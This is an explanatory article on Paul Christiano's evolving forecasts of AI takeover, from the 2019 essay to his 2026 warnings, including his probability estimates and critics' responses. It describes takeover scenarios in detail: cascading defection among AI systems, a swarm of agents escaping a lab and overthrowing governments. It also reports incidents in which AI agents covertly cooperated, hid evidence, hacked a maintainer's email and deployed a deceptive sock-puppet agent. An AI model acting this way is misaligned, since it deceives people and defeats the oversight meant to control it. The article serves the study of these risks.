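On AXRP in December 2021, Christiano explained why people could not simply stop delegating to AI. He compared badly aligned AI to bad employees, and imagined ten of them for every human. People might have nobody else nearly as efficient to give the work to, and they might discover the problem too late. With that many bad employees, the danger would go beyond embezzling a little money, because they could seize the machinery people would need to hand the work to someone else.

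Christiano did not expect much of a fight. By default, he pictured a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. Part of the trouble is that judging systems over longer periods would fix every failure people had seen, so those worried about the remaining risks would have no past example to point to and no clear demand to make.

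In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky, Christiano put more weight on a sudden ending. He agreed there was a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower people, who have little opportunity to resist. He also thought AI might go from only doing research to controlling everything in less than a year. But he rejected Yudkowsky's scenario of a single failure, in which an AI quietly becomes able to build molecular machines and rapidly kills everyone. He argued that earlier, slightly weaker systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. He also argued that training would weed out systems that hid their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. And he thought AI able to double the pace of AI research should also be able to greatly speed up alignment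 research.

The 2019 essay was vaguest about why many systems would fail at once, a question Christiano took up in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He argued that one rogue system is not much of a problem in a world full of AI, because the others will oppose it or alert people. As in a human revolt, joining a takeover makes sense for a system only if it expects the rest to join too. So there are two stable situations, one in which every system behaves and one in which none does. As in the 2019 essay, a war could start the collapse, but here it spreads because each defection makes the remaining systems think a takeover is more likely to succeed.

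A standard model of riots shows how sensitive this can be to small differences. Suppose there are 100 systems, and each defects once a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first defection sets off the second, and soon all 100 have defected. But if only the second system changes, so that it needs two others instead of one, the revolt stops at one defector.

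Christiano also worried about what systems would learn from small failures. If an AI wrecks the server it runs on and its developers penalize it, it may learn not to misbehave, or to misbehave only on a scale large enough that nobody can punish it afterwards. He said it was unclear which lesson training would teach. If the problem was real, he expected clear experimental evidence in advance. But he doubted that people would act on it, and thought companies would carry on even if a language model threatened to murder a user's family.

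In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (October 2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano how a takeover would happen. Christiano's typical bad case was still a gradual loss of understanding, followed by a failure that might well be abrupt. At that point people might be unable to switch the systems off, but he thought it more likely that they would be unwilling, because a country at war would not turn off its robot army. He also saw a danger in keeping AI out of armies while it went on improving, since an AI that escaped would not be bound by that restriction and its advantage would grow with every improvement. He was also interested in less likely risks that could arrive especially soon, in which something drastic happens before AI has spread through the economy, and this became his main warning in 2026.

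### What his numbers measure

Christiano's probabilities measure different things, though people often quote them side by side as if they were comparable. In 2019 he gave a figure of about 10% in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, and confirmed that it meant a change in expected value, or how much worse AI risk makes the future on average. In April 2023, after seeing people misread numbers he had given on a podcast, he set out his estimates in the post *My views on "doom"*, where he used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

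| When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, AI Impacts | About 10% | Average loss of the future's value |
| December 2021, AXRP | 10–20% | Average loss of the future's value from failing to align AI |
| February 2023, talk | "Tens of percent" | Rough plausibility of the failures he described |
| April 2023, post | 22% | AI takeover (15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds) |
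| April 2023, post | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI (11% from takeover, 9% from other causes) |
| April 2023, post | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI |

The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano's estimate of takeover risk did not necessarily rise between 2021 and 2023, because a 22% chance of takeover implies an average loss of 10–20% of the future's value if a takeover destroys between about half and nine-tenths of it. He thought that only about half of takeovers would kill most people, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little.

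Christiano warned readers that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. He also assumed that people would try to prevent the worst. Without any such effort, he put the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 50% instead of 15%. His timelines were long by today's standards. In 2021 he gave about even odds that within 40 years AI would let people get things done twice as fast.

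### What other researchers thought

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports on a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, of whom 75 (56%) responded. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, each of the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

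Respondents favored none of the five scenarios clearly. The median answers for all five fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, rating their own certainty at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Christiano's view had gained ground in one respect, since 69% had become less worried about the single superintelligence scenario after entering the field.

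The survey probably understates support for his first scenario. Clarke and colleagues counted it only if neither the second scenario nor the single superintelligence also occurred. Christiano expected a robot takeover to follow soon after the events of Part I, so a respondent who agreed with him completely might have given the first scenario almost no probability.

### Losing control without misaligned machines

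*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) presents a more developed version of Critch's idea. It argues that small improvements in AI could lead humanity to lose its influence without any sudden takeover. The paper looks at the economy, culture and the state, which people control partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, less visibly, through being needed. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and civil servants has to keep them reasonably content, whatever its constitution says. As AI takes over the work, these systems have less reason to serve people.

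Losses in one area can then deepen losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the version they published at a machine-learning conference, that economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. They think the resulting losses could be effectively irreversible.

The outcome of gradual disempowerment resembles Christiano's first scenario, but the cause is different. His scenario depends on a failure of intent alignment, in which AI systems pursue proxies that no longer match what their operators want. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, because the operator may be a company or a ministry that no longer has much reason to care about the public.

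Christiano's question to Critch is also the strongest objection here. If AI systems are aligned, people will have assistants that understand politics and economics better than any lobbyist does, and these assistants would see the danger coming, explain it, and help their users organize against it. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose bargaining power, and good advice doesn't restore it. A redundant worker can't threaten to strike, even if an assistant explains exactly how the government is becoming less responsive to the public. That answer is convincing for the late stages but much less so for the early ones, when people still have votes, property and jobs, and a warning would do the most good. The best reason to doubt that early warnings would be enough is Critch's scenario, in which company boards hear the warning and continue because their rivals will.

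*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams may win if they work more efficiently, even if their output reflects human values less well. Important work could then drift from those values while humans are still nominally doing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

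*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares future states to countries that live on oil revenue and so have little need for their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the two Gulf monarchies. Both share a good deal of their oil wealth with citizens who have little say in government, and this illustrates the argument better than poverty would.

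*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a condition that the oil states don't clearly meet. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Christiano explained on AXRP that AI systems would refuse to give it back, which requires them to be misaligned. If the systems are obedient, whoever commands them must be the one refusing, and the danger starts to look like a conventional seizure of power by other people.

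## 2026: Christiano warns of a rapid loss of control

By autumn 2026, the danger Christiano talked about most was a takeover before AI has spread through the economy. He described it in a written statement, three public lectures and a second interview with Patel.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise numbers.

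Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, a yearly series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The three evenings, 9 to 11 November, covered alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening, in which Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a world where AI systems are in charge, as humans are today, and where anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped governments would step in to lower the risk, but expected it to stay exceptionally high even then.

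Much of the press coverage, including *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), led with his remark that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer kills roughly a quarter of Canadians, so their chance of being killed by AI would have to be about 25% for the remark to be true. A 50% chance of takeover would be just about enough if only half of takeovers kill most people, as he thought in 2023. His September figure of 15% would be too low, unless he was also counting risk beyond the next three years.

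On 16 November Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen. He said the risk of a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) would arrive within a year if there was no slowdown.

| Date (2026) | Event | Probability | Period | Condition |
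|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% | One year | None (all things considered) |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% | Three years | None (all things considered) |
| 9 November | AI takeover | About a coin flip | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
| 16 November | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | One year | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much |
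| 16 November | Superintelligence | Perhaps one in three | One year | No slowdown |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds Christiano's November estimate, which makes his one-year figure look as if it had more than doubled since September. It may not have, because in ratio terms 4% is already nearer to 10% (2.5 times larger) than to 1% (four times smaller). Christiano did sound more alarmed, though, and told Patel that these worries had grown on him over the last few weeks.

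The November figures are consistent with each other. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving in that time, then a takeover risk above 10% implies a more than 30% chance that people would lose control of it if it arrived. If that chance were 50%, the takeover risk would be about 17%.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wrongly attributes to Christiano a widely read estimate of a 20% chance that AI will stop people from living normally within a year. Wilkins cites Dellinger (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, for other quotations from the same lecture, but Dellinger attributes the 20% to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris's estimate also covers more than takeover, since it includes collateral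 damage such as major wars and the release of bioweapons.

### The intelligence explosion

Christiano's argument starts with AI companies' efforts to automate their own research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems able to do all of its research within 18 months. Christiano's own guess ranged from several months to several years.

Once AI does all the research, each improvement in training methods produces more and better researchers, who look for the next improvement. The runaway growth that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Christiano thought six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

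Two things work against this. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose better software doubles the efficiency of AI in six months, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes one and a half times as much research. Twice the researchers finish it in four and a half months. The doubling after that takes less than three and a half, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take under two years. Now suppose the researchers often have to wait for chips, so twice as many get only 1.4 times as much done. The second doubling then takes almost six and a half months, each later one takes longer still, and the thousandfold gain takes seven years.

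Christiano called the evidence on this very uncertain, but thought the feedback might be strong enough. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to justify that much credence. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years. In this scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips until about ten years of progress fits into six months. Patel puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His estimate for a software-only singularity is far below Christiano's one in three within a single year, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that civilization needs a plan for this possibility.

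Patel's view is somewhere between theirs. He spent a year and a half arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits what they can do at work, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

Christiano's main evidence for speed comes from mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of results in about a month, and he argued that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that he called this an alarming "warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed in the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, though it also attracts far more investment. The comparison is also weaker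 because a computer can check a proof line by line, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

Christiano's forecast concerns full automation, so a company's seeing no speed-up in its research today would be little evidence against it. If humans still do half the work at their old speed, research can go at most twice as fast, however fast the machines are, and if humans do a tenth, at most ten times as fast. A company could therefore see little acceleration for years and then a great deal as the last human tasks disappear. Nobody has yet observed that last stage, which makes the forecast hard to test.

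### From high scores to a takeover

Companies now train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Christiano thinks these agents may come to pursue goals that are only correlated with reward, and may undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done to achieve those goals. He described this influence-seeking in his 2019 essay, and he believes incidents in 2026 show that it is more than a theoretical possibility.

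In the lectures he discussed the attack on Hugging Face, which came after OpenAI's agents had covertly cooperated. He also described a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Field (2026) recounts in *‘Sock puppets’* that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its assignment, but a human maintainer was in its way. The agent hid the evidence, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable.

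Here an AI system deceived a real person doing their job, which is worse than cheating on a coding test. But the agent was trying to finish an assigned task, and an agent with only that aim has no obvious reason to overthrow a government. It would need a goal that control of the world would secure, such as getting high scores in general. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story have a goal of this kind, and seize power to make sure that the news they record is always perfect.

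Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the takeover that Christiano outlined to Patel. It resembles the Hugging Face incident on a far larger scale. A swarm of agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thought this might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stressed that the timing was very uncertain.

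In the second lecture, Christiano said that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If a government then tried to shut the system down, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether AI was out of control or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it. In 2019 he had predicted that educated people would stay divided for years about whether anything was wrong. In the 2026 scenario, the same confusion would need to last only long enough to delay a response.

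### The call to pause

A company that saw its systems slipping out of control could in principle stop, but Christiano fears that by then the drawbacks of stopping would be too great. If the company held back a powerful model for safety reasons, an adversary might steal the model or the methods for building it and race ahead. American policymakers would then have to choose between continuing work they considered dangerous and stopping while another country carried on. He called this one of the most likely ways to end up in an extremely bad situation.

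The thieves might not need much skill. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that they reached the workplace chat service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) and reinforcement learning now, until their security is good enough. That would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. In Toronto he had asked more broadly for "not training GPT-7" or any other bigger, smarter model until the industry has the means to slow down later. He admitted that few people share his view. If everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic shared it, he thought, a pause would be reasonably likely.

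The security argument should appeal even to people who doubt that AI will turn on anyone, since they also don't want an adversary to benefit from the companies' research. But a pause at two companies would not stop their competitors, so it would serve national advantage only if theft would otherwise shrink the two companies' lead more than the pause would. Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

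Christiano now has some power to act on his advice. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) reports that he sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which approves the safety and release of new models. It called his appointment a very political and unreassuring signal. Wilkins argued that the board seat undermines his warnings, and asked why people who believe their company might wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. Dellinger thought it fair to expect more from Christiano than warnings and promises of better oversight, and noted that urgency also helps safety nonprofits raise money.

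In his September statement, Christiano had conceded that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thought it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also argued that the leading developers can do a lot without waiting for a treaty, such as slowing down, sharing evidence about the risks and working towards common standards.

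The criticism is about his conduct, so his forecast could be right even if his critics are right about the seat. His defence depends on what the committee achieves. He asked the public to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and by that standard the obvious test is whether OpenAI stops the work he says should stop.

### How far he has changed his mind

Much of Christiano's 2026 argument is old. He still argues that training favours whatever scores well, that people cannot undo the result, and that supervision fails once people can't follow what the machines are doing. In October he predicted that humans would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to check AI. Relying on AI in this way was also the last step in his 2019 account of how influence-seekers get past their inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh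 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

Christiano's near-term scenario no longer includes years in which AI systems gradually move into companies, police forces and armies. On AXRP in 2021, he still pictured 100 billion AI workers whose changes people could not roll back. In the 2026 version, AI need not do any work outside the company that built it. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might have abilities that people could not compete with.

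This also removes a difficulty in the second scenario, which required rival systems across the economy to turn on people at about the same time. That would be much easier for a swarm of agents inside one company, perhaps copies of a single model.

In his 2019 essay, Christiano allowed that a fast enough takeoff would produce the same basic problems inside one lab, so he has changed his forecast more than his theory. The change is still big, because he had expected slightly weaker AI to transform the world first. He defines a slow takeoff as one that includes a four-year doubling of world output, which has not happened. If superintelligence arrived within a year and explosive growth followed, that would therefore be a fast takeoff.

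In 2022, Christiano was counting on AI to help with alignment research, but a faster takeoff also leaves less time for that. He still hopes for this help, but now the AI would have to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

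A slow takeoff would not have ruled out a takeover from inside one company either. About five months after Christiano's 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could pull far enough ahead to overpower everyone else even if AI developed gradually, because a short lead matters more when technology moves quickly. If progress ran a hundred times faster than in the industrial revolution, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of nineteenth-century progress. Theft would shrink such a lead. The better security that Christiano wants would make it safer for a company to stop, but if the company continued, less theft would also leave its AI further ahead of anyone who might oppose it.
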